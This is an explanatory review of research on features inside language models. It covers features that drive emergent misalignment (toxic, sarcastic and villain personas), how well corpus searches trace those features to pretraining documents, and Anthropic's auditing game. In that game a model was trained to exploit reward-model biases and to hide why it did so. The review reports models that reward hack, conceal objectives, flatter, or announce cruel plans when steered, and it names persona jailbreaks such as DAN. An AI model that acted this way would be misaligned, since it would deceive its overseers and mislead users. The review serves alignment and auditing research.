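The last column gives the number of pages that would pass the same activation cut-off in a million-page sample with the corpus's own proportions. It is calculated by multiplying each count by the topic's share of the corpus and then by 24. Literature supplies twice as many top pages as politics in the equal-share sample but only a tenth as many in the corpus. Finding out which topic gave a model most of its exposure to the feature therefore requires the figures in the last column.

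Even those would describe only this corpus. The Olmo team chose the topic proportions in Dolma 3 Mix partly by training many small models on different mixtures and seeing which did best on a set of tests. Other developers will have chosen different ones.

Vetter and colleagues also checked whether features that are active more often in the corpus cause more misalignment when used for steering. They found no significant correlation ($r = 0.17$). With 23 features, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be significant at the 5% level, so this test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

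### Searching a substitute for the training data

Meta, Google and Alibaba have not released the data behind the four models, so Vetter and colleagues searched Dolma 3 as a proxy. They argue that the real corpora are probably similar because those also draw heavily on web crawls. This is reasonable for broad kinds of text, but making a corpus from a web crawl mostly means discarding pages, and developers differ in which pages they discard.

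The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion pages and kept 9.7 billion, less than 4%. They blocked known spam and adult sites, dropped pages that were very short, very long or very repetitive, and kept only pages with English text. The length limits help a search by removing the worst cases for both maximum and mean activation. But a search of Dolma 3 will understate how much adult material activates a feature in another developer's corpus if that developer kept the adult sites.

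Two-thirds of the pages that passed the first filters were exact copies of other pages. Once the duplicates are removed, a speech that appeared on a thousand websites counts as one document, although a model trained on less carefully cleaned data might have processed it a thousand times.

Dolma 3 Mix consists of web pages, academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles, with no collection of novels. If a feature for villains formed partly on published fiction, a search of this corpus could at best find web pages that resemble that fiction. The corpus also contains some pages too recent to have been in Llama 3.1's training data, because its web crawls run to the end of December 2024 and Meta released the model in July of that year.

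The search is also limited because the sample of a million pages contains only about one in every 3,000 of the 3.15 billion web pages in the full Dolma 3 Mix. Even if the full mix were the real training data, the sample would almost certainly miss any particular page that a model had learned from.

Wang and colleagues took their top examples from two open proxies, WebText (a collection of web pages) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations between users and chatbots). A proxy is easily mistaken for the data it represents. For example, an appendix to their paper attributes the toxic persona's top documents to "our pretraining dataset", but the figure it cites labels them as WebText examples.

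### The interpretability illusion

The choice of corpus can also affect what a feature appears to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They looked at single neurons, meaning single numbers in the model's activations, because sparse autoencoders were not yet used on language models.

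In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and described an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who searched only one of these corpora would have found a clear explanation that failed on the other two.

To see how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four corpora. The annotators did not know whether a set contained a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 20 of 25 top-activating sets and 4 of 29 random sets. Across the four corpora, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

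Both annotators also found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for random directions. A random direction is unlikely to represent any concept the model uses, but sorting sentences along it still produced lists that looked meaningful. A coherent list of top documents is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a coherent meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, BERT assigns similar activations to similar sentences, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often near neighbours with something in common. Second, each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space, so a different corpus supplies a different group of neighbouring sentences. Third, people are good at seeing patterns. Of the six annotators, the most cautious found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and the most generous found 1.6.

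The paper divided the sentences in each corpus into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23–30% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, but it happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of the pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, and the paper doesn't conclude that directions are meaningless. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, likewise concludes from this work that BERT has some directions with a stable meaning despite the illusion.

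Sparse autoencoder features should be less prone to this than neurons or random directions, because training selects directions that are active on only a few tokens. Steering also gives independent evidence, since a feature that makes a well-behaved model talk like a tyrant is not an arbitrary direction, whatever its top documents look like. But a feature can be active on several kinds of text, and a search can only find the kinds that the corpus contains.

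A varied corpus makes it less likely that a pattern in a feature's top documents comes from a quirk of one dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this argument for The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. In that study, the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two of the datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of context.

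The 24 topics allow a similar check on the results of Vetter and colleagues. For some features, no topic accounts for more than 10% of the top 1,000 pages (an even spread would give each topic about 4%). Such a list is hard to attribute to a peculiarity of one topic. The check is less reassuring for other features, whose top pages are concentrated in a few topics.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, and in a sense Vetter and colleagues did. They picked their features using explanations based on top-activating text from elsewhere, then searched a new corpus for documents that activate those features. If the search for a feature labelled "manipulation" returns pages about manipulation, the label also fits the new corpus. But this does not independently show that misalignment involves manipulation, because a person chose the features partly for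 having labels like that.

### Below the top of the ranking

The top-ranked documents for a feature show only its strongest activations. Vetter and colleagues read the top 1,000 pages, or 0.1% of their sample, and treat them as representative of what the feature means. They justify this by pointing out that activation falls quickly, by a factor of 3 to 15 between rank 1,000 and rank 30,000, depending on the feature.

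That is a steep drop, but there are 29 times as many pages between those two ranks as above them. If activation falls as a fixed power of rank, the top 1,000 pages account for half of the total activation in the first 30,000 when the drop is 15-fold, but only a tenth when it is 3-fold. So for some features, most of the activation may come from pages that nobody read, which could be milder versions of the top pages or about something else.

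One remedy, based on the five bands that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, is to read documents from several levels of activation. The middle levels may be more informative about misalignment than the highest, because fine-tuning raises a feature on ordinary prompts, where it may never become as active as it is in a villain's monologue. The closest comparison would be with documents on which the feature is about as active as it is when the misaligned model answers a question.

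## What the documents show: persona features

Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues both found features that produced misalignment when used for steering, and read the documents that activated those features most strongly. Many of these documents have a distinctive voice, in which someone boasts, mocks, threatens or gives terrible advice. Wang and colleagues call a feature a persona feature if it seems to represent a character with consistent traits that the model can simulate, rather than a single trait such as rudeness. The documents are one of several reasons to interpret the features this way, and they support this interpretation better for some features than for others.

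### GPT-4o's "toxic persona"

The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o was #10, the "toxic persona". Wang and colleagues print three of the web passages that activate it most:

- A wartime transcript in which a German fighter pilot tells a corporal how he enjoyed firing into mansions on a mountainside.
- A mock-patriotic history of Texas, which credits the state with reintroducing slavery by using almost 80,000 German prisoners of war.
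- A news report on the Ernies, Australian awards for sexist remarks. It covers a menu that insulted the politician Julia Gillard and a slogan about rape that students had put on drinks holders.

Feature #10 responds to more than fiction. None of these passages is a story about a fictional villain, and the paper's phrase "morally questionable characters" covers real airmen, politicians and students as well as invented people. OpenAI's summary for general readers prints the airmen passage again, along with two that read like fan fiction. In one, a girl schemes to trap Harry Potter into marriage, and in the other, a man explains his foolproof system for seducing women. Two of the five different passages in the two publications are therefore fiction, but five hand-picked excerpts can't show how common fiction is among the top documents.

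The passages under "morally questionable" also vary widely. One speaker enjoyed attacking civilians, while another wants to marry a boy who hasn't agreed. The Texas passage quotes nobody, and its irony would fit equally well under one of the sarcasm features.

Some of these documents condemn the people they quote. The Ernies exist to shame the winners, and the article with the airmen's transcripts warns readers that the transcripts are disturbing. A model can still learn to imitate a bad character from such documents, because during pretraining it has to predict the next word of the pilot's speech, and it does so better by imitating him, whatever the journalist thinks of him. A filter that removed only text endorsing cruelty would keep both articles.

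The passages come from WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so they lean towards things people like to share. Wang and colleagues did not train the autoencoder on this dataset, although the wording of their appendix suggests they did.

In the conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the top examples for #10 include requests for the model to produce bad speech itself. In one, the user asks the chatbot to play a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law. In another, the user asks it to complete sexist sentences in a "toxic" way, and in a third, the user asks for more offensive examples of discrimination. The requested speech is closer to what a misaligned model produces than anything in the news reports.

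### Three kinds of sarcasm

The printed examples for the three main sarcasm features, #89, #31 and #55, differ more than the labels suggest.

| Feature | Web passages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| #89, sarcastic advice | A yoga parody that tells readers to land on their necks; a mock guide to creating a hostile workplace; a mock solution to climate change | A request for a sexist remark; answers that give the opposite of good advice about passwords and sex |
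| #31, sarcasm and satire | A song review, a political article and a football report, each describing someone as sarcastic | Requests for sarcastic articles about GPT-3, a mass shooting and a business-planning method |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks in a personal story about disability, an account of a visit abroad and a comic email exchange | A role-play with a sarcastic teacher; an ironic "bravo" to the chatbot; a joke about a huge refund |

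All six excerpts for #31 contain the word "sarcastic" or "sarcasm", so a keyword search would have found them. None of the excerpts for #89 or #55 contains either word. The web passages for #31 also mostly describe sarcasm rather than use it. The football report, for example, mentions an assistant coach's sarcasm but is not itself sarcastic. The passages for #89 are sarcastic throughout but never labeled as such, so finding them would have required a search by feature or a lot of reading.

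Feature #55 is the only one of the four whose label mentions fiction. Wang and colleagues describe it as responding to sarcastic quotes from fictional characters, but the three web passages in the table look more like comic or personal non-fiction in which narrators report their own sarcastic replies. The other top documents may contain more fiction. Based on these three, "sarcastic dialogue" would be a safer label.

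The highlighted tokens are of little help in checking these labels because, as with the toxic persona, activation often peaks on tokens that seem irrelevant. In the examples for #31, these include a comma and the "to" in "effort to ramp up".

The steering results give the labels some independent support. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona to GPT-4o, it recommended more illegal actions but didn't make more factual errors. Adding #31 could make the model state falsehoods, as one might expect from a feature for saying the opposite of the truth. Feature #55 most readily produced satirical or absurd answers.

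A similar match appears in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues trained some models on obviously wrong advice, such as telling a person with nosebleeds to spend more time in the sauna. These models tended to activate #31 and #55, and they gave absurd answers more often. Models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, whose top documents play down the significance of events in fiction. One example of the subtly wrong advice tells a driver that flickering dashboard lights are only condensation and pose no real safety risk. A feature for understatement would help to produce that answer. But none of the models behaved exactly like GPT-4o steered with any single feature, so a misaligned model's behavior seems to come from a mixture of features.

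The sarcasm features are also only partly separate findings. Their directions and that of #340 ("what not to do") are much more similar to each other than those of random features, though far from identical. The autoencoder may have split one broad ability into several overlapping parts.

### Five kinds of evidence for a persona

Wang and colleagues do not rest the name "toxic persona" on the web documents alone. They list five kinds of evidence:

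1. In the pretrained model, the top web documents contain toxic speech by morally questionable characters.
2. In the chat model, the top conversations contain jailbreaks, the answers to them, and passages that users had flagged as offensive.
3. Among jailbreaks, the feature responds most to those that give the model a new character.
4. Steering with the feature makes GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character.
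5. The feature's direction points towards words such as "killing", "executions" and "assault".

The third item comes closest to testing whether the feature represents a character or just harmful subject matter. Persona jailbreaks, of which "Do Anything Now" (DAN) is the best known, ask the model to play a different character, while some other jailbreaks only ask for dangerous information under the pretext of historical research.

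Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 real-world jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. OpenAI's o3-mini judged which prompts described an atypical, transgressive persona in detail. The detection results in the previous section come from these prompts. The AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) was 0.96 for separating the persona prompts from ordinary instructions and 0.93 for separating them from other jailbreaks.

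Even the second figure doesn't fully establish that the feature responds to the assigned character. Persona jailbreaks may be longer than the others, and they tend to describe the character as having no morals, so the feature might respond to the length or to that description instead. A useful control would be a set of equally long prompts, some that assign a harmless character and some that reject all moral limits without assigning a character.

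Steering gives more direct evidence of a character. When asked to make a wish, the steered model asked for power over the lives of all people, and its design for a religion included sacrifices and frightened followers. These answers share a personality, although none of the questions mentioned one. Some of the steered text is garbled, and OpenAI's summary calls steering a "blunt instrument" that can produce incoherent or broken-off replies.

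The last kind of evidence comes from the logit lens, which compares a feature's direction with the directions the model uses to choose its next token. The closest tokens are the ones the feature would most directly promote. For #10, they include "killing" and "attackers", but also "car" and "allot". For #89, they include "align", "mission" and "cycles", which have no obvious connection to sarcastic advice. The logit lens therefore supports some labels much better than others, perhaps because these features are in the middle of the model, and later layers do much more processing before the model chooses a token.

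Three of the five items concern text that activates feature #10, and two concern its effect on the model's output. The agreement between the two groups is good evidence that the feature represents something like a nasty character, but no item tests where the model learned it.

### How a learned character could cause broad misalignment

Wang and colleagues propose that these features explain emergent misalignment. A model may learn many personas during pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning that rewards bad advice in one subject can then make that advice more likely by making a bad persona more active. The persona includes other behaviours, so the model also behaves badly in subjects the fine-tuning never covered.

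This account makes a prediction about the training loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the answers it is supposed to learn. Let $h$ be an activation, $d$ the toxic persona's direction and $L$ the loss. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

$$L(h + \alpha d) \approx L(h) + \alpha\, d \cdot \nabla_h L(h).$$

If the dot product is negative on the bad examples, making the feature more active lowers the loss, so training directly favors strengthening it. Wang and colleagues checked this by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona and measuring the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. Steering reduced the loss on all the datasets of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all the correct ones.

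The change in loss also helps predict whether a dataset contains bad advice. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.82 for single prompts and 0.91 after averaging over 6,000 prompts. A random classifier would score about the proportion of bad examples, which may have been half or more, so 0.82 may be less impressive than it looks.

However, when the team steered with the same feature, the model didn't make more factual errors. One possible explanation is that a more reckless tone makes a wrong answer more probable when the training example supplies it, but isn't enough to make the model invent wrong answers of its own.

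Reinforcement learning experiments give the account some further support. In the original experiments, another model wrote the bad answers, so a model trained on them might have picked up traces of that model's instructions. Wang and colleagues instead trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers and supplied no text to copy. It still became broadly misaligned, most strongly in a version without safety training. The grader's single score per answer conveys very little information, so they suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes said it had a "bad boy persona", or mentioned DAN and "AntiGPT".

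Misalignment from insecure code also disappears quickly. It took 6,000 examples of insecure code to produce, but the team removed almost all of it with 120 examples of secure code. The same amount of training on correct health advice left a misalignment score of 0.5%. So few examples could plausibly make the usual assistant persona more active again, but it is hard to see how they could remove a newly built set of harmful dispositions.

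This evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already has. It is weaker evidence of which documents the model learned that persona from. News reports, fan fiction, old jailbreak prompts and any of GPT-4o's later training before the experiments could all have contributed. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the pretrained model, so the direction was probably there before the chat training, which narrows the possibilities somewhat.

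Two papers propose different mechanisms. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) bases its mechanism on the overlap between a model's features. If training adds an amount $\eta$ of direction $d_j$ to an activation, a neighbouring feature with direction $d_i$ gains about $\eta\, d_i \cdot d_j$. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, raising the trained feature by 1 would raise its neighbour by about 0.3. The paper reports that features linked to misalignment-inducing data are closer to harmful features than those linked to other data, in models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

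On that account, a villain feature could strengthen because it lies close to features for bad advice, even if strengthening it did nothing to lower the loss. The loss experiment suggests that this closeness doesn't fully explain the rise of GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. The two explanations are also compatible, since features for bad advice and bad characters may lie close together because the two appeared together in pretraining documents.

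*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* departs further from Wang and colleagues' account by proposing that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to simulate characters, tell them apart and keep them consistent. It has the model answer a questionnaire about moral values in different roles, then measures how much the answers vary between characters and how stable they are within each character. If fine-tuning only strengthens a villain, the model should still be able to play other characters distinctly when asked, but if the whole ability is deteriorating, its characters should become harder to tell apart and less consistent. A list of villainous documents isn't enough to distinguish between these accounts, because the same documents could activate the same feature in either case.

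### The assistant features that weaken

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of the ten that best realigned misaligned models when reactivated by steering, seven relate to answering questions, explaining things or giving advice. The other three respond to sad news, quotes in official announcements and formal documents.

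The feature that fell most, #-1, was also the best at realigning the models. Steering with it brought misalignment and incoherence scores below 1% in every misaligned model, whereas the other realigning features all increased incoherence.

The top web documents for feature #-1 are instructional and explanatory, much like consumer advice, and OpenAI notes that they resemble ChatGPT's usual tone. In conversations, the feature peaks at the end of the marker that opens each assistant turn, where it is the most active feature in the autoencoder. Someone with only the web documents would probably call it a feature for how-to articles, while someone with only the conversations might think it detected formatting. OpenAI considers both and calls it an "assistant persona" feature. Pretraining may have given the model a feature for patient explanation, which chat training then attached to the assistant's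 role.

If so, the origin of aligned behaviour raises the same problem as the origin of misaligned behaviour. Ordinary how-to pages activate the feature and may have helped to form it, but the model later learned its assistant role from quite different data. Although the web documents help explain the assistant's tone, they don't show which training examples taught the model to adopt that tone when a user asks a question.

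Subtracting many of the best realigning features from the original GPT-4o had only a limited ability to make it misaligned, while the toxic and sarcastic features could both misalign and realign a model. OpenAI therefore calls the misaligned personas "drivers" of misalignment and the assistant features "protective". This difference makes sense if a model needs another character to take over when the assistant weakens. Alternatively, adding a dry, practical tone may suppress lurid answers whether or not losing that tone caused them.

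Vetter and colleagues saw similar changes in open-weight models, where features for refusals, crisis support, empathetic language and the assistant's identity all weakened. Strengthening a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25% in the model trained on bad medical advice. The team did not search their web pages for documents that activate these weakened features, so they have no documents to compare with OpenAI's how-to articles.

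### Villains, coercion and rhetoric in open-weight models

Three patterns recur in the web pages that Vetter and colleagues read for the two Gemma models, Llama and Qwen. Some features retrieve pages about dark characters, often fictional, who manipulate or dominate others. Others retrieve pages about coercive control, submission and justified violence. A third group retrieves pages on many subjects that share a style, such as mockery or cynical criticism. Most of the pages are blogs and opinion posts on political or moral topics, along with character descriptions from fan websites.

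The clearest villain persona feature is #16410, the Gemma 3 feature for requests that try to make the assistant "evil". Its logit lens tokens are "immoral", "sinister" and "sadistic". Steering with it makes Gemma 3 introduce itself as a harmful assistant and suggest cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they are only hypothetical. The web search for this feature returns villainous characters.

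This repeats the pattern of GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, which also activated on shady characters in web pages and persona jailbreaks in conversations. The agreement is impressive because the model, autoencoder and corpus were all different. Vetter and colleagues chose #16410 partly because its explanation mentioned jailbreaks, but that didn't guarantee its web pages would be about villains. Persona jailbreaks are rare on ordinary web pages, so villains were the closest match the search could find.

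Llama's feature #16205 belongs to the pattern of domination and control. It activates on descriptions of gaslighting and abusive relationships, and its explanation mentions both the experience of victims and the behaviour of abusers. Its activation shift was among the five largest in the models trained on bad medical and legal advice. Steering with it produced a misalignment rate of 21%, with 6% of the answers incoherent.

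The top pages for this group of features include first-person accounts of abuse, many presumably written to warn or support others. A feature that makes a model behave worse may therefore activate on testimony against that behaviour. When Vetter and colleagues later wanted harmful examples for fine-tuning, they had a language model grade whether each document condemned or normalised abuse, because high activation alone didn't distinguish the two.

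This makes it hard to clean a pretraining corpus with such a feature. Deleting its top pages would remove survivors' accounts along with any pages that glorify abuse. It might also leave the model with fewer examples of people recognising manipulation and objecting to it. Whether deleting the pages would make the model better or worse is an open question, and the list of pages isn't enough to answer it.

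The pages retrieved for sarcasm features cover widely different topics but share an ironic or cynical tone. Those retrieved for jailbreak features are about exploiting loopholes and getting around restrictions. Removing a few topics would have little effect on these features, whereas the villain and domination features are concentrated in fewer topics. Vetter and colleagues conclude that features relevant to misalignment don't always correspond to directly harmful content and may come from patterns of style spread across the web.

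The features activate broadly across topics such as politics, literature and social life, but adult content is an exception. Few adult pages activate a given feature, but those that do activate it strongly. Some match the feature's meaning, for example through dark role-play or coercive submission. Others seem to activate it through the urgent calls to action typical of adult advertising. An advert that tells the reader to click immediately has the insistent tone of someone giving orders, though it isn't villainous in the ordinary sense.

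A few very active pages can fill the top of a ranking without accounting for most of the total activation. Suppose each topic has 41,700 pages, 1% of the adult pages have a mean activation of 10, and 30% of the politics pages have a mean activation of 1. Adult pages fill the top 417 places with a combined score of 4,170, but the politics pages ranked below them have a combined score of about 12,500, three times as much.

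Vetter and colleagues suggest that a feature's meaning matters more than how often it is active, since activation rate did not correlate significantly with induced misalignment (r = 0.17). This result is hard to interpret because it comes from a small number of features pooled across four models. The Gemma 2 autoencoder activates about 100 of its 131,000 features on each token, and the Gemma 3 autoencoder about 50 of 262,000. An average feature is therefore about four times as active in Gemma 2, for reasons unrelated to personas. But Gemma 3 has by far the strongest feature for steering, so pooling could hide a positive relationship within each model.

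### What recurs, and how much of it comes from the labels

Both studies found features for jailbreak personas and for sarcasm. Arditi and Chen had also found both kinds in Llama and Qwen. These features vary greatly in how strongly they affect behaviour. For each kind, the table gives the highest misalignment rate from steering with a single feature while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. It also includes the strongest feature of any kind.

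| Model | Evil or jailbreak persona | Sarcasm or parody | Strongest feature overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 11% | Jailbreak persona |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36% | 10% | Megalomaniacal declarations |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 9% | Propagandistic praise (25%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 10% | Machiavellian strategist (16%) |

The 36% for Gemma 2 comes from an appendix and is based on 61 out of 170 answers, rather than the usual total of 240. That may be why the main results instead list a feature for gender morality, at 35%, as the model's best.

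An openly evil character is the strongest influence in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and arguably Gemma 2, but not in Llama. Llama's feature for the DAN jailbreak reached only 7%, well below its features for grandiose praise and abusive control. Sarcasm had a modest effect in all four open-weight models, with rates between 9% and 11%, whereas in GPT-4o the sarcasm features ranked directly after the toxic persona. The general idea of a misaligned persona applies across models better than any particular persona does.

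The pattern of coercive relationships may not be limited to the open-weight models. Wang and colleagues briefly describe #10 as "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", so GPT-4o's autoencoder may combine in one feature what Llama's separates. This comparison is uncertain because an autoencoder with 2.1 million features would usually divide concepts finely.

The logit lens doesn't carry over well either. It links Llama's feature for abusive control to "resourceId" and "Avec", and Gemma 2's feature for gender morality to fragments of code. The labels for these features depend almost entirely on the texts that activate them and on the steered answers.

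These categories also recur in large part because of how Vetter and colleagues hand-picked their candidates. In GPT-4o, steering came before interpretation, so the feature for understatement made the final list without needing a suspicious label. In Llama, a feature for understatement or first-person narrative could be just as influential and never have reached the steering stage.

Some of the explanations were also weak. One Gemma 3 feature activates mostly on common function words, and its label, "Taboo Content Framing", seems to come from the tokens it promotes, such as "immoral" and "slavery". Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was subjective and may have missed relevant features. Neither study reports having people label the top documents without knowing which feature the documents activated or whether that feature had caused misalignment.

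The judge models influenced the results in both studies. Wang and colleagues' grader checks for clear signs of intent to harm, such as fantasies of enslaving humanity. A feature that makes GPT-4o rant like a tyrant will score high, while one that makes it slightly careless with the truth may barely affect the score. This is partly why cartoonish villains are prominent among the top features. The grader also classifies obviously satirical answers separately and doesn't count them as misaligned, which probably understates the effect of the sarcasm features.

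Vetter and colleagues could remove much of their selection effect by steering with all of the top 200 features in each model, including those with dull explanations. They report that testing one feature at one strength takes 40 to 90 minutes for the smaller models, so testing 200 features would take 6 to 13 days per model on a single GPU for each steering strength.

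## Finding the documents behind a hidden objective: the auditing game

The web pages that activate a persona feature may have had nothing to do with how a model learned it, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Vetter and colleagues could check this. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment without this uncertainty. Researchers had one language model write a set of documents and trained another model on them. They then asked four teams, who knew none of this, to find out what was wrong with the trained model.

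### A model that exploits its grader

Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that learns to imitate people's judgements of answers. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has a consistent flaw, the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

The researchers invented 52 such flaws, or biases. One is that reward models supposedly give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette. Another is that they prefer poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread), a later study of the same model, describes this second bias.

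The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that cited a fictional Oxford study and presented all 52 biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and, at the same time, never to admit why it did so.

The resulting model also exploited the five biases Anthropic had held out, and new ones introduced during testing. The only link between chocolate and extra verses is that the documents describe both as things reward models like. Anthropic therefore concludes that the model had learned a general objective, pleasing reward models, on top of any separate habits. The model's use of the held-out biases is also good evidence that the documents influenced it, since the study is fictional and no training example demonstrated those five behaviours.

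### Three teams with the data and one without

Three of the four teams received a representative sample of the training data along with the model. The fourth had only API access, according to the United Nations University's summary, *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*. It could send prompts and read the answers, but it couldn't see the training data or the model's activations.

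After a period of open-ended investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to explain the root cause and list all the model's other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The key step was finding the small set of documents about reward models. A team could then read the full list of biases in those documents or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

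The teams could also get this far without the features, by prompting the model. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started its answer with a fake private note about what it should remember not to mention, and it sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models.

The result is weak evidence of how much the features contributed, because the losing team lacked both the data and the activations. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. People can't play the game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt.

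AI agents can play the auditing game repeatedly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of its games. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The developers had used this game while building the agents, so the win rates may be too high.

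### From an odd answer to the training documents

One researcher on the best team found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", then looked through the active features. The training samples that most activated one of these features discussed reward-model biases.

An auditor can also start with something strange that the model has done. The omelette example works like this:

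1. The model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe.
2. The auditor lists the features that are active while the model writes the recipe. Many concern cooking, but a few don't.
3. For each unexpected feature, the auditor retrieves the training documents that activate it most. Some of these features lead to documents about reward-model biases.
4. The documents describe dozens of other biases, which suggest an objective and give the auditor more behaviours to test.
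5. The auditor switches the features off and on to see whether the chocolate depends on them. Anthropic found that it did.

Both routes choose features because they are active on a particular text. Unlike the persona studies, neither starts by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, so an auditor who has only the finished model can use them. But most features active on a recipe would be active in any model, so someone has to notice the ones that don't belong. That is easier when those features concern reward models than when they concern, say, food advertising.

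### Comparison with text search

Semantic search ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. When Anthropic used the winning team's prompt as the query, semantic search found the documents just as well. The prompt and the documents both discuss unintended behaviour in AI systems, so the search could match them without using the model's internals.

The omelette recipe is a harder query because its text doesn't mention reward models. Semantic search returned other recipes, but the features active on the recipe included those for reward-model biases, because the model's training had linked the two subjects.

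Looking at features one at a time also matters. As an invented example, suppose an activation has a cooking part and a reward-model part. The odd recipe has the values (5, 1), an ordinary recipe has (5, 0), and a document about reward models has (0, 5). By cosine similarity, the odd recipe is much closer to the ordinary recipe (0.98) than to the document (0.20), so a search that compared whole activations would still return mostly recipes. Ranking by the reward-model part alone puts the document, with a value of 5, above the ordinary recipe, with a value of 0.

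A keyword search for "reward model" would presumably have found the documents at once, but the auditor would have had to think of that phrase. A search for "chocolate" would return the documents that mention the chocolate bias, along with every ordinary chocolate recipe in the data.

*Position* argues that sparse autoencoders tend to do no better than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want, and that the autoencoders' successes have come from discovering unknown concepts. These results fit that distinction. The team's prompt already contained the idea of a badly behaved AI, while the omelette recipe contained no such clue. But a single recipe can't show how often using features would succeed where semantic search fails.

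### A feature that is active in every conversation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses sparse features to reproduce the computations of the model's layers. They trained the transcoder on pretraining-style text that included the fictional documents but no conversations.

One of its 10 million features represents the biases described in the Oxford study. In ordinary documents, the feature is active almost only where the text mentions the study or those biases, but in conversations it is active almost everywhere. The researchers formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about Paris.

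This complicates the omelette example. If the features in the original game behaved the same way, they would have been active on a normal recipe too, and an auditor who compared odd answers with normal ones would have discarded those features. Comparing the model with the original Haiku on the same conversations should have found them, because the original Haiku had not been trained on the documents.

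Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the bias-related features to see which behaviours depended on them:

| Behaviour | Demonstrated in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best one-word soup ingredient | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

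The two behaviours without demonstrations fell sharply, as expected if they came from the documents through these features. The chocolate answer also changed, but the features contributed only weakly to it. Stronger pathways ran directly from features for things like herbs to the word "chocolate". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues think the model learned these direct pathways from the demonstrations.

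Tracing features to the training documents that activate them finds documents that explain the objective, but the model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes probably came more from training examples that demonstrated it. Removing the documents and keeping these demonstrations might have left much of the habit intact. Finding the demonstrations responsible could require another method, such as scoring training examples by their gradients.

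Anthropic says that interpretability can "causally implicate these data in model behaviors", but suppressing a feature tests only whether the behaviour depends on that feature. We can be confident here that the documents produced the feature because the researchers invented the biases and planted the documents themselves.

### Training the autoencoder on the documents sought

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that Anthropic trained the game's autoencoder on the audited model's own activations, using data that included the planted documents. Most searches don't have this advantage.

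An autoencoder can learn only a limited number of features, and training favours those that most reduce the average reconstruction error. Suppose a feature for reward-model biases would reduce the squared error by 4 on every token about them, while the least useful feature in the dictionary reduces it by 0.5 on one token in 1,000, or 0.0005 on average. The bias feature would reduce the average error more if more than one token in 8,000 were about those biases (0.0005 / 4 = 0.000125). If the training data contain nothing about them, the feature would not reduce the error at all.

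A concept can sometimes be detected even when it has no feature of its own. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared autoencoders trained with and without examples of the tench, a kind of fish. A single feature detected tench accurately when the examples were included, and a combination of features learned for other things could still detect it, though less completely, when they were left out. An auditor would find such a combination harder to identify, because each feature in it has some other meaning and the documents that activate it most will mostly be about that meaning.

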